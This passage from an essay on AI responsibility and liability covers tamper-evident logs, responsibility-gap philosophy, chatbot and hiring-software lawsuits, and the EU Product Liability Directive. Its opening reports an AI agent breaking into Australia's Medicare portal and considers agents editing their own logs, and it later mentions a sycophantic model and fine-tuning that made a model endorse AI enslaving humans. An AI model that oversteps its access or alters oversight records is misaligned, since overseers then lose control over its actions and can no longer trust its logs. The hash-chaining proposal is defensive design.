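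If an agent can get into its operator's systems, as OpenAI's did, it might be able to edit the log. To make edits detectable, each new entry can include a content hash of the previous one, so that changing an old entry breaks its match with the next. An intruder who controls the whole log could recalculate every later hash, so the operator should regularly send the latest hash to a separate system that the agent can't reach.

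Logs for a system like the hospital's cost little to store. A thousand conversations a day at 50 kilobytes each come to about 18 gigabytes a year, which would fit on a phone. Privacy is a stronger reason to delete the logs early, because they contain patients' questions about their health. But OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the Medicare break-in, and it is now reviewing runs back to November 2025. Deleting logs after 30 days could have erased the records of the break-in before OpenAI found it.

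## Is anyone morally responsible for what nobody foresaw?

A complete log might show why the hospital's assistant told a patient to stop a blood thinner three days before surgery. It might also show that nobody at the hospital, the vendor or the developer expected that answer. The patient's family would probably still want to blame someone, and philosophers disagree about whether that blame would be justified.

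Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that nobody is to blame for some of the harm learning machines do. He starts with ordinary products, whose behavior people know from a manual or common knowledge. Those who use such a product in the normal way therefore have control over it and take on responsibility for the results. If a candle burns down a house, the person who lit it is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

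His argument about learning machines goes roughly like this:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she knew the relevant facts and had enough control to act differently.
2. A machine that learns in use changes its own behaviour, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do in a given situation.
3. They therefore lack control over what it does and aren't responsible for the resulting harm.
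4. Nobody else is responsible either.
5. Society must stop using such machines or accept a responsibility gap.

Matthias considers it unrealistic to give up the machines. In one of his examples, an elevator that learns the traffic patterns in an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer can reply that the elevator had adjusted its own settings since installation, so nobody could have predicted or prevented this wait. Such errors aren't ordinary defects, because the elevator learns by trial and error.

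Matthias acknowledges that harm with nobody to blame is not new. If a technician steers a Mars rover by radio during a sandstorm and it falls into a hole, nobody is to blame and society bears the loss. He worries that learning machines will make such cases much more common.

### Foreseeing an act and foreseeing a kind of act

The manufacturer couldn't have known that this elevator would strand this executive on this day, but it knew that the elevator would make mistakes while learning and that some of them would keep people waiting. It also had some control over waits it couldn't predict. For example, it could have added a fixed rule that sends the nearest car to anyone who has waited five minutes.

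Matthias concedes that manufacturers can make statistical predictions, for example that 97% of elevators will run within 1% of their best performance. He considers these predictions useless for assigning responsibility because they don't rule out errors. Yet people often blame someone for taking a risk even when he couldn't foresee its exact outcome. They blame a driver for speeding past a school, for example, though he doesn't know which child he might hit or whether he will hit one.

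Suppose the hospital's assistant gives dangerous advice once in 10,000 questions, and patients ask 30,000 questions a year. The chance of at least one dangerous answer in a year is

1 − 0.9999^30,000 ≈ 0.95

A hospital that knew this rate could hardly say it didn't foresee the harm, even though it didn't know which patient would get the bad advice.

Sometimes even the kind of harm is hard to foresee. Before 2025, few people would have guessed that fine-tuning a model on code with security holes could make it say that AI should enslave humans. A vendor that did this in 2024 would have had a good excuse, but the excuse is much weaker now that Betley and colleagues have published their experiment. Whether a developer can claim not to have foreseen a harm therefore depends partly on what other people have already found out.

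### What can a maker promise?

In *Learning robots and human responsibility* (2006), Marino and Tamburrini ask how much a manufacturer can guarantee about a machine that learns from examples. They discuss a demanding standard called "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning. A program meets this standard if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the rule it learns is wrong in at most a fraction ε of new cases.

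The simplest version of this has a textbook formula. If a program picks a rule that fits all its training examples from a list of N rules, one of which is exactly right, it needs no more than about

m = (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / ε

examples. Suppose Bank A's loan program chooses among 1,000 possible cut-offs. To be 95% sure of a cut-off that is wrong about at most 1% of applicants, the bank needs (6.9 + 3.0) / 0.01, or about 990 past loans.

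This guarantee holds only if the new applicants come from the same population as the old ones, the records contain no mistakes, and the list includes a good rule. The last condition is hard to check for a task like recognising tigers in photographs. Marino and Tamburrini add that some fairly simple kinds of rule are impossible to learn to this standard with a reasonable amount of computing. In practice, manufacturers mostly rely on tests, which also assume that later cases will resemble the test cases.

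Even when all the conditions hold, the guarantee limits how often the program is wrong but not how much harm its mistakes do. A manufacturer that honestly promises a low failure rate still can't promise that none of the failures will be disastrous, and it can know this when it sells the machine.

### Is it wrong to deploy a machine that nobody can predict?

People who release a machine they know to be unpredictable may deserve blame for releasing it, even if they couldn't have foreseen what it then did. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, think a military commander can be culpable if he knowingly uses an unpredictable system on a mission and it unlawfully kills civilians. They think the same of a manager who puts a car on public roads knowing that nobody can sufficiently predict its behaviour. They are less sure about the car's developers,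 who usually have less say in that decision.

Matthias allows in a footnote that the elevator's manufacturer might deserve blame for selling it without a proper warning. He treats this as a separate point, partly because there may have been no safer elevator to sell. But if people can be to blame for the sale, then someone is responsible in many of the cases where he sees a responsibility gap.

Releasing an unpredictable machine isn't always wrong, though. Matthias also describes a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, but this causes more false alarms, so some healthy patients will get a frightening diagnosis. If the designers and the clinic are open about this, and the alternative is no diagnosis at all, it's hard to say what they did wrong.

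OpenAI's launch of the flattering version of GPT-4o is easier to criticise. Its testers had warned that the model felt off, and the company could have kept the previous version running a little longer. Both the cancer program and GPT-4o were unpredictable in Matthias's sense, but OpenAI had a weaker excuse for releasing its model.

### Does responsibility require control?

Marino and Tamburrini also question whether responsibility always requires control. Parents are sometimes responsible for damage their children do, and factory owners for damage their workers do, even when no clear causal chain connects the parent or owner to the damage. A common justification is that those who profit from an activity should also bear its costs.

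This is a good reason to make someone pay, and the law can do that without finding anyone at fault. It is a weaker reason to blame someone. People who blame a parent for a window her child broke usually think she failed to supervise the child, which she could have done. Marino and Tamburrini themselves say the supposed gap concerns only moral responsibility.

Johnson (2014) argues in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* that deciding to use a machine nobody can control is separate from deciding to accept that nobody answers for it, though Matthias treats the two as one decision. She describes accountability as a relationship in which someone owes an explanation to a forum, such as the public, which can ask questions and impose consequences. People create these relationships through laws, professional codes and shared expectations, and no machine's design forces them to stop. There are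 no reports that anyone at OpenAI told its agent to break into Australia's Medicare statistics portal, but an OpenAI executive still had to answer questions at a parliamentary inquiry.

Johnson also denies that technical progress must lead to uncontrollable machines, because funders, regulators and customers influence what engineers build. Robert Sparrow, whose work on autonomous weapons she discusses, argued in 2007 that neither the programmers nor the commander nor the weapon itself could be responsible for what such a weapon did. He concluded that using one would be unethical and so, at least for weapons, chose the option that Matthias had dismissed as unrealistic.

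Johnson's argument works well for explanations but less well for blame. A building's owners could agree that the technician on duty answers for every long wait. Someone would then be accountable, but the agreement wouldn't make it fair to blame a technician who had done nothing wrong.

This dispute is partly about what responsibility is. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, connect it to an older debate about reactive attitudes such as resentment and gratitude. One side holds that resentment is appropriate only towards people who really are responsible for a harm. The other holds that being responsible just means being someone the community's practices treat as a proper target of resentment. Matthias's gap makes most sense on the first view, since on the second a community could close it by changing its practices, even though nobody had control.

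### Four gaps instead of one

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think that Matthias described only one of several problems. They distinguish four:

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | A person who deserves blame | An automated car has an avoidable crash that no driver, manufacturer or supplier could individually have predicted or prevented |
| Moral accountability | A person who can explain her reasons to others | A doctor can't tell a patient why a program led her to a diagnosis |
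| Public accountability | An official who can explain a decision to citizens | A US state uses a contractor's software to allocate welfare benefits, and the contractor can't or won't say why it made mistakes |
| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to do it | A manager sincerely believes that limiting her product's harmful effects isn't her job |

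Active responsibility concerns the future, so this gap can exist before anything has gone wrong.

Closing one gap can leave the others open. Even if the hospital compensates the patient, she may never get an explanation. If an engineer works out from the log why the assistant gave its advice, that doesn't show anyone could have prevented it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn against expecting too much from explainable AI, because an explanation may come only after the harm and make sense only to a few specialists. Conversely, someone can be to blame for using a system she can't explain, if she knew that she couldn't and that this was dangerous.

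Their proposed remedy is meaningful human control, an idea from the debate about autonomous weapons. The version they use, which Santoni de Sio developed with Jeroen van den Hoven, has two conditions. "Tracking" means the whole system, including its staff, responds to the reasons of the relevant people. "Tracing" means at least one person involved in its design or use understands what it can and can't do, knows that others may rightly blame her for its behaviour, and can act accordingly.

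Suppose surgeons want patients to ask them before stopping any medication, but the vendor has prompted the assistant to give short, confident answers because customers like them. If the assistant follows the prompt instead of the surgeons' reason, it fails the tracking condition. To meet the tracing condition, the hospital could put a pharmacist in charge who knows that the search step sometimes fetches the wrong leaflet and who can switch the assistant off. Her knowledge wouldn't be enough if she needed the vendor's permission to do so.

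The proposal allows for some unpredictability, since neither condition requires anyone to predict every answer. But Santoni de Sio and Mecacci accept that it may rule out systems that reprogram themselves in ways that don't demonstrably follow the relevant people's reasons. For those systems, their position is close to the option of not using them. They call their proposal a sketch and don't say how much the pharmacist has to know.

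### When the nearest person gets the blame

A hospital might try to put a human in control by having a nurse approve every answer before a patient sees it. If she gets 200 answers an hour, she has 18 seconds for each, which isn't enough to check the leaflets. When a dangerous answer gets through, the log will record that she approved it.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes positions like the nurse's. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, a person in a moral crumple zone takes the blame for a failure she had little control over, which protects the technology and the people behind it.

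In 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Operators made the accident worse by shutting off backup pumps. The control room had no direct display of the cooling water level, so they had inferred it from the level in another tank, which was full. Newspapers reported that human error was the main cause of the accident.

Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and one of the pilots raised the plane's nose when he should have lowered it. The angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading and stopped announcing a stall. When a pilot lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning came back, making the correction seem like a mistake. Airbus knew about the sensor problem and had begun replacing the sensors,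 but not yet on this plane. According to Elish, American news reports focused on the pilots.

Elish also discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. Its software misidentified the pedestrian, and the car's built-in safety features were off because Uber's own software was driving. The local police chief soon said that Uber was probably not at fault but didn't rule out charges against the safety driver. A video showed her looking down before the crash, and prosecutors charged her in 2020. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think that Uber and Arizona's authorities share the blame, because Uber chose to test unfinished technology on public roads and the state allowed this to attract technology companies.

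The operators still bear some blame. Elish says that the Air France pilots had enough information to react, and the safety driver's job was to watch the road. She argues that they got more blame than their share of control justified. She chose these accidents to illustrate the idea, so they don't show how often it happens. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave massive overdoses in at least six accidents in the 1980s. Its operators couldn't tell something was wrong unless patients complained of pain. The accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already found the manufacturer at fault.

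People can also make the opposite mistake of blaming nobody because so many contributed. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands, and it existed in bureaucracies and corporations long before learning machines. The vendor's new search code and the developer's new training data together caused a jump in complaints about the hospital's assistant, but each company could truthfully say that its own change had looked nearly harmless.

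The hospital could have prevented this gap by giving someone the duty to test the whole product after every change. The vendor is the obvious choice because it puts the parts together. If the vendor then skipped the test, it would deserve blame, even though nobody had foreseen the bad answers.

### Do the remaining gaps matter?

Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, deny that there are any responsibility gaps. In their view, some of the harm from these machines is blameless, and for the rest, people such as designers, manufacturers or regulators are indirectly to blame. They think the real question is whether a machine's level of risk is morally acceptable.

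To apply this to a particular case, people need to know how much care is enough. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss a comparison by Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, who point out that bridges sometimes collapse with nobody to blame, and that society accepts this if the engineers took all reasonable precautions. For AI, Simpson and Müller want the tolerated failure rate to be as low as technologically feasible.

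Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that it is still unclear whether anyone can set standards of care for AI as engineers have for bridges. If developers alone decided what was feasible, they would also decide when they are blameless. Courts have faced a similar problem in medical negligence cases, and have moved away from relying only on the profession's own opinion of what was reasonable. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp may be right that every harm is either blameless or someone's fault, but until there are standards for AI, people often won't be able to tell which.

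Peter Königs took a different sceptical position in 2022. According to Champagne (2025), in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, Königs accepts that autonomous robots create responsibility gaps but says that these needn't be a problem. Champagne objects that, given what "responsibility" and "gap" mean, a gap that bothers nobody makes no sense. This objection is mostly about words. Königs could drop the word "gap" and say that for some harms, as with the rover in the sandstorm, nobody is to blame and nobody needs to be.

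*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) makes the more useful criticism that the concept itself is defective, and proposes replacing it with two others, epistemic responsibility gaps and control misalignments. Judging by their names, the first would probably apply to the hospital if someone at the vendor was careless but the patient can't identify them because nobody kept a log. The second would probably apply if the vendor's prompt determines what patients hear about their medication when the surgeons should decide. The hospital could fix the first problem with better records and the second by giving the surgeons a veto over the prompt, and neither fix requires anyone to show that nobody was responsible.

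Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that some responsibility gaps are even welcome when a choice is tragic, such as when a hospital has one intensive care bed and two patients who will die without it. People cope with such choices by telling themselves that the choice wasn't tragic, by delegating it, or by making it and living with the psychological consequences. A doctor who delegates the choice to a colleague only passes on the burden. Danaher suggests that delegating it to a machine would lighten the burden, but only if people accept that nobody is responsible for the result. If the doctor had to answer for the machine's choice as though it were her own, she would be no better off.

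Someone would still have to decide what the machine should take into account, such as the patients' ages or their chances of survival. The family of the patient who didn't get the bed could reasonably ask that person to explain. Also, Danaher's argument applies only when every option is bad. The advice about the blood thinner wasn't a tragic choice, because the hospital's leaflet already had the right answer.

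Suppose, though, that the hospital, the vendor and the developer all took reasonable care, and the patient followed the assistant's advice and had a stroke. Even if nobody deserves blame, she may need months of rehabilitation, and someone will have to pay for it.

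## Who is liable when a changing system causes harm?

A patient who has a stroke after following an AI assistant's advice may get compensation even if nobody deserves moral blame. Her lawyer would normally consider three kinds of claim. A negligence claim argues that someone was careless, while a product liability claim argues that a product was defective, whether or not anyone was careless. She can also argue that a company is liable for those who act on its behalf, as a hospital is for its nurses. All three are much older than learned systems, and a system's opacity affects what she has to prove in each.

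### Carelessness, defects and agents

To win a negligence claim, the patient has to show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused her injury. The American judge Learned Hand proposed a well-known test of reasonable care in 1947. Skipping a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the harm. Suppose a hospital could check each software update on old scans for €4,000, and that a bad update would do €500,000 of harm before anyone noticed. If one update in 50 is bad, P × L is €10,000 and skipping the check is negligent. If one in 200 is bad, P × L is €2,500 and it isn't. The answer changes at one in 125, and a hospital that can't see inside the system may have no idea which side of that line it is on. Courts rarely do this arithmetic, but they weigh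 similar things.

The patient also has to show that the check would have found the fault and prevented her injury. Most of the records she needs for this belong to the companies she is suing.

Under product liability law, a developer can't escape liability by showing how careful it was, because the test is whether the product was as safe as people are entitled to expect. The injured person still has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused her injury, which is hard if the system usually works and nobody can say why it failed this time.

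When a nurse gives careless advice at work, the patient doesn't have to explain what went on in the nurse's head to make the hospital pay. A similar rule for software would remove much of the problem of opacity. But judges developed the existing rule for people, and software isn't a legal person that can be careless.

### Can a company blame the machine?

Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that passengers could apply for the cheaper bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. Moffatt relied on this and booked two flights. According to another page on the airline's website, passengers couldn't apply after travelling. Air Canada refused the refund and argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot.

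Rivers (2024), who decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* for a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, took the airline to be arguing that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called this "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. He ordered Air Canada to pay 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

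Air Canada never explained how its chatbot worked, and Rivers didn't need to know to decide the case. He found that the airline had failed to take reasonable care but didn't identify a precaution it should have taken, so the standard he applied was close to liability without fault. Air Canada didn't produce the contract terms it relied on, and a better-prepared company might have made him give fuller reasons. The ruling doesn't bind other courts. Sookman (2024), in a commentary also titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, describes the ruling as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools.

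In the US case *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley claims that Workday's screening software discriminated against him when he applied for jobs with its customers. Workday wasn't the employer, but in July 2024 a federal court in California allowed the case to continue on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent. Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* explains that the employers had plausibly delegated to Workday their traditional job of rejecting or advancing candidates. An employer is normally liable for what its agent does, but on this theory the agent can be liable too.

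In May 2025 the court let Mobley pursue the age claim on behalf of other applicants aged 40 or older who choose to join. Workday had objected that its tools could affect applicants differently depending on the employer. According to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025), the court considered the use of Workday's recommendation system a "unified policy" sufficient for a joint case. If the objection had succeeded, any vendor whose product behaves differently for each customer could have used the same argument to prevent claimants from suing together.

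Workday argued in January 2026 that the federal age discrimination law doesn't protect job applicants from practices that merely have a worse effect on older people, but the court refused to dismiss the claims, HR Dive reports. Mobley's separate request for class certification was still pending that spring, according to Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit*. None of these rulings decides whether the software discriminated against anyone.

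Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself by saying that the system caused the harm autonomously. It can still use other defences, including that the harm was unforeseeable. The manufacturer of Matthias's elevator, for example, could still argue that nobody could have foreseen that particular wait.

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 assigns some responsibility before an accident happens. The government can authorise a self-driving vehicle only if a company, the authorised self-driving entity, takes general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle continues to meet the legal test for self-driving. The person in the driver's seat is immune from prosecution for most offences that arise from how the car drives itself. A 2018 act makes the insurer compensate injured people first and lets it recover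 the money from whoever else is liable. An injured pedestrian therefore doesn't have to find out whether an update caused the crash before being compensated.

### What counts as a defect in a system that learns?

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, replaces a law from 1985 and makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault. Its definition of a product includes software. According to the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, software counts as a product whether a customer installs it or uses it over the internet, and providers of AI systems count as manufacturers.

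Information isn't a product, however, and the recitals give e-books and media files as examples. The vendor of the hospital's assistant might argue that the advice to stop a blood thinner was information, like a sentence in a medical textbook. The patient could answer that she is suing over the software that produced the advice, and that software can cause damage through what it does when it runs. Her argument seems stronger, but the directive doesn't explicitly cover chatbots' answers.

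The directive doesn't cover free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. Supplying software in exchange for personal data usually counts as commercial. If a company builds an exempt model into a product it sells, the company is liable for the model's defects, but the model's authors aren't.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including any ability to keep learning after sale. The recitals add that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop "unexpected behaviour" should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm. This largely closes Matthias's gap for compensation, because failing to predict what its product would learn does not by itself excuse the manufacturer. A warning alone doesn't make an unsafe product safe either.

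A product isn't defective just because a better one exists, even if the better one is an updated version of it. Otherwise, releasing an improvement would mean admitting that the previous version was defective, and developers would have a reason not to release improvements.

### Control after the sale

A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after it put the product on the market. This makes sense for a refrigerator, because the manufacturer can't prevent a later owner from damaging it. The directive removes the defence if the defect comes from something still within the manufacturer's control, such as software, an update, the lack of an update needed for safety, or a substantial modification.

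A manufacturer has control if it makes changes itself, authorises others to make them, or is merely able to supply updates. A developer that serves a model from its own computers can replace the weights at any time, so it probably keeps control for as long as it offers the service.

Another defence protects a manufacturer if scientific and technical knowledge at the relevant time wasn't advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible, so a developer can't use the defence merely because it hadn't read the research. The relevant time can extend through the whole period in which the manufacturer controls the product, so a vendor that fine-tuned a model on insecure code before Betley and colleagues' experiment could lose this defence by keeping the model in service afterwards.

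### Getting at the evidence

The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but the directive gives her several ways to do this without reverse engineering a neural network.

If a claimant presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence it has. This can include documents the defendant must compile from its records, and the court can require it to present them in an understandable form. The disclosure must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. If the defendant doesn't comply, the court presumes the product was defective.

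The court also presumes a defect if the claimant shows an obvious malfunction, or a breach of mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of damage she suffered. According to the recitals, a product that lacks legally required logging functions breaches such rules. Once she establishes a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if such defects typically cause that kind of damage.

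The most important provision for opaque systems applies when a claimant still finds it excessively difficult to prove her case despite disclosure. She then only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The recitals mention machine learning as a possible source of such difficulty, and under them she doesn't have to explain the AI system's characteristics or how they make proof harder.

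Defendants can rebut all these presumptions. A company with complete logs and good test results may be able to show that its product worked properly, while one that can't explain its own system will have more trouble doing so. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* reports that the European Justice Forum, a group representing business interests, has asked for official guidance on the presumptions. Business leaders and lawyers at a meeting held by the forum warned that inconsistent national rules could increase the risk of litigation.

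### Whom the directive leaves out

Only individuals, not companies, can claim for damage they suffer themselves. They can claim for death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property they don't use exclusively for work, and loss of data they don't use for work. Purely financial loss, discrimination and breaches of privacy don't create liability by themselves.

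These rules would not cover Moffatt's lost money, Mobley's rejections, Bank B's refusal of a loan, or the hospital's own costs if it had to recheck a thousand scans. Claimants in these cases need another legal basis, such as contract, discrimination law or negligence.

The European Commission proposed a second law in 2022, the AI Liability Directive, to make negligence claims easier. A claimant would have had to show that the defendant had broken a duty of care, that the AI system's output had caused the damage, and that the defendant's fault was reasonably likely to have influenced the output. The court would then have presumed that the fault did influence the output. For example, someone harmed after a company skipped a required test wouldn't have needed to prove that the skipped test led to that particular output. Courts could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk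 systems.

The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. A person with a physical injury can still use the Product Liability Directive's presumptions. The withdrawal matters more to people with other kinds of loss, who have to prove the causal link under national rules.

The directive also covers only products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026, a date that the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) moved forward by one day. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, but the recitals treat a substantially modified product as new. A large enough update in 2027 could probably bring a diagnostic tool from 2025 under the new rules.

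EU countries have to write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and many have been slow. In early November, Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) counted only Hungary and Croatia as finished and found no significant progress in 13 countries, including France and Spain. That count seems too low, because Lithuania had adopted its law by August, according to LexBlog's *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (2025, since updated), and Germany published its act on 27 October. Ireland still hadn't published a draft on 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). If a country misses the deadline, an injured person normally can't rely on the directive itself against a private company.

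National versions also differ. Eversheds Sutherland report that Finland and Sweden have dropped the word "excessive" from the requirement that a claimant face excessive difficulty. Finland's draft also omitted the defence for undiscoverable defects, according to Inside Privacy. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) explains that German courts can order third parties to disclose evidence and can have an expert examine source code or training data before the other side sees them.

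The directive doesn't apply in Great Britain, where the Law Commission proposed similar reforms in October 2026. According to Mondaq's *Will Great Britain Follow The EU With Reform Of Product Liability Law?* (2026), when proof is exceptionally difficult, the defendant would have to either accept the alleged defect, with damages starting at 50%, or try to rebut a presumption of defect. If a company that fails to rebut the presumption pays in full, contesting it is worthwhile only if the chance of success is better than even, leaving aside legal costs.

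### A missed clot after an update

Suppose a German hospital buys a tool in early 2027 to look for blood clots in lung scans. A device maker sells the tool, which runs on an AI supplier's model. In June the supplier retrains the model and sends out an update with the device maker's consent. A week later the tool marks a scan as clear, a hurried radiologist agrees, and the patient goes home with a clot that leaves her disabled.

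| Possible defendant | Basis of the claim | What the patient has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Device maker | Defective product | The tool was unsafe and this caused her injury |
| Model supplier | Defective component | The model made the tool unsafe and this caused her injury |
| Importer or EU representative, if the device maker is outside the EU | Same as for the device maker | Same as for the device maker |
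| Hospital | Negligence, its own or the radiologist's | Someone failed to take reasonable care and this caused her injury |

Neither the device maker nor the supplier could avoid liability by arguing that the defect first appeared in June, because the device maker had consented to the update. If both are liable, the patient can recover the full amount from either. They can divide it between themselves later, so a dispute over how much the supplier's data and the device maker's code each contributed doesn't delay her compensation. The radiologist's mistake doesn't reduce what the manufacturers owe her, and a clause in the hospital's contract can't limit her claim under the directive.

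She would ask for the log that shows which version read her scan, the update notice, and the supplier's test results. Suppose these results show the following numbers of missed clots per 1,000:

| Scans from | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Older scanners | 40 | 60 |
| Newer scanners | 60 | 20 |
| All scanners, if half the clots come from each | 50 | 40 |

Her hospital has an older scanner. If the new version misses the same 40 clots as the old one plus 20 others, the chance that the update caused her clot to be missed is

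(60 − 40) / 60 = 1/3

If a court asks whether the update more likely than not caused the error, then on these figures alone it would have to answer no in her case and in those of the other 59 patients, even though the update caused 20 of the 60 errors.

A patient whose clot was missed by the updated system could have her scan run through the old version. If that version finds the clot, she knows that the update made the difference. But if the supplier has deleted the old version, a court can't make the supplier disclose it, because the duty to disclose covers only evidence that a defendant still has.

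She may do better to argue that a tool that misses 6% of clots on a common type of scanner is unsafe, whichever version introduced the problem. If the court agrees, it can presume that the defect caused the damage, because a missed clot is the kind of damage to expect from such a defect. The manufacturers would reply that the new version is safer overall and that no tool finds every clot. The directive doesn't settle whether patients at hospitals with older scanners are entitled to expect that an update won't make the tool worse for them.

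If an injured person sues only the device maker, a German court can still order the supplier to disclose evidence. But if the supplier refuses, the court does not presume a defect, because that presumption applies only when the defendant refuses.

Her claim against the hospital depends on other evidence. She would need to know whether anyone there had read the update notice or tested the new version on the hospital's own scans, and how long the radiologist looked at her scan. A hospital that received no notice would have a good defence for not testing, but not necessarily for how the radiologist read her scan.

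### What if the hospital retrained the tool?

Now suppose the hospital's own engineers retrain the model on local scans after the June update, and the retrained tool misses the clot. Under the directive, someone counts as a product's manufacturer if they substantially modify it outside the original manufacturer's control and then supply it or put it into service. The hospital could then be liable even if it was not careless.

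Liability depends first on who controlled the retraining. If the device maker had built in a retraining function and encouraged hospitals to use it, the change would probably count as within the maker's control, and the maker would remain liable. Epic's second sepsis model, which each hospital fine-tunes on its own patients, may work this way. If the engineers had bypassed the normal settings to access the weights, the hospital would be in a much weaker position.

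The retraining also has to be substantial. If product safety rules set a threshold for this, that threshold applies. Otherwise, the retraining must change the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's initial risk assessment didn't foresee, and it must also create or change a hazard or increase the risk. Improving the tool within limits the manufacturer had planned for wouldn't qualify. If the manufacturer had assessed the tool only for adults, retraining it for children's scans probably would qualify if that made errors more likely.

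Under the directive, people who make products for their own use count as manufacturers, and the recitals cover products made for publicly funded services. So the hospital would seem to have a weak argument if it said that it had never put a new product into service and had only kept using a tool it bought. But no court has yet applied these provisions to a hospital that retrains a model.

The hospital could also escape liability by proving that the defect lay in a part of the product it hadn't modified. An engineer who replaces a car's brakes, for example, can show that the new brakes had nothing to do with a faulty airbag. But retraining can alter every weight in a model, so the hospital may have no unmodified part to identify as the source of the defect. It could instead run the scan through the model as it was before retraining. If that version also misses the clot, the fault may well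 have come from the supplier. If it finds the clot, the maker and supplier have good evidence that the hospital introduced the fault.

A hospital that plans to retrain a tool should save a copy of the version it received. It should also get the maker's written consent to the change, since consent brings the change within the maker's control.

### Does strict liability discourage updates?

The traditional argument for strict liability, or liability without fault, is that manufacturers can spread losses that would ruin an individual. Marks & Clerk's *Law Commission Consulting On Changes To Product Liability Law* (2026) quotes the Law Commission's version of this argument, along with a second reason, that injured people have trouble getting evidence. Suppose one lung scan in ten shows a clot, the tool reading the scans misses 40 of every 1,000 clots, and each missed clot costs €5,000 in compensation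 on average, because doctors catch most of them in time. Compensation then comes to €200,000 over 10,000 scans, or €20 a scan. Hospitals can pay that through the price of the tool much more easily than one disabled patient can pay for her own care.

Strict liability may also lead to better precautions. Under negligence, a supplier gains little from taking a precaution that a court wouldn't think to ask about, and outsiders know too little about opaque systems to think of many precautions. A supplier that must pay for every missed clot has a reason to look for any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents.

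The objection is that a supplier afraid of lawsuits may leave an old model in place when a new one would save lives. Whether this happens depends on which errors the supplier has to pay for. In the example, for every 1,000 clots, the update corrects 20 errors and introduces 10 new ones.

| | Keep the old version | Update everywhere | Update only the newer scanners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed clots per 1,000 | 50 | 40 | 30 |
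| Cost if the supplier pays for all of them | €250,000 | €200,000 | €150,000 |
| Cost if it pays only for errors that the update introduced | €0 | €50,000 | €0 |

An update that reduces missed clots overall saves the supplier money if every missed clot leads to compensation, but doing nothing is cheaper if only patients harmed by the update can win. Courts could end up mostly compensating patients harmed by the update, because a patient whose clot the old version would have found has more striking evidence than one whose clot both versions miss.

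The directive reduces this problem by making manufacturers liable for failing to supply updates necessary for safety, at least while they control the product. But it doesn't require them to supply updates in general, so it gives them no similar incentive to improve an already acceptable tool. A substantial modification also restarts the ten-year period in which injured people can sue, which gives suppliers a reason to avoid large changes to old products. These rules are so new that there is no evidence yet on how suppliers will respond.

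Fear of liability could also make suppliers more selective about their updates. In the table, updating only the newer scanners leaves the fewest missed clots and costs the supplier no more than any other choice under either rule. But the supplier can choose this only if it tests the update separately on each type of scanner before release.

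## How can a regulator approve a system that will change?

A regulator approves a learned system based on tests of one version. Once the developer retrains the model, those results describe a version that is no longer in use. Forbidding updates wouldn't solve the problem, because the world changes too, and the four clinical systems that Kopanitsa followed all got worse when staff didn't update them. Requiring a new approval for every update would be slow, and developers might stop making small repairs. Composer can get a new version about every five hours, so if Cursor needed approval for each one, it would have to apply up to 1,750 times a year.

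American and European lawmakers have chosen similar compromises. The developer describes future changes in advance, and whoever assesses the original system also assesses those changes.

### A plan for changing a medical device

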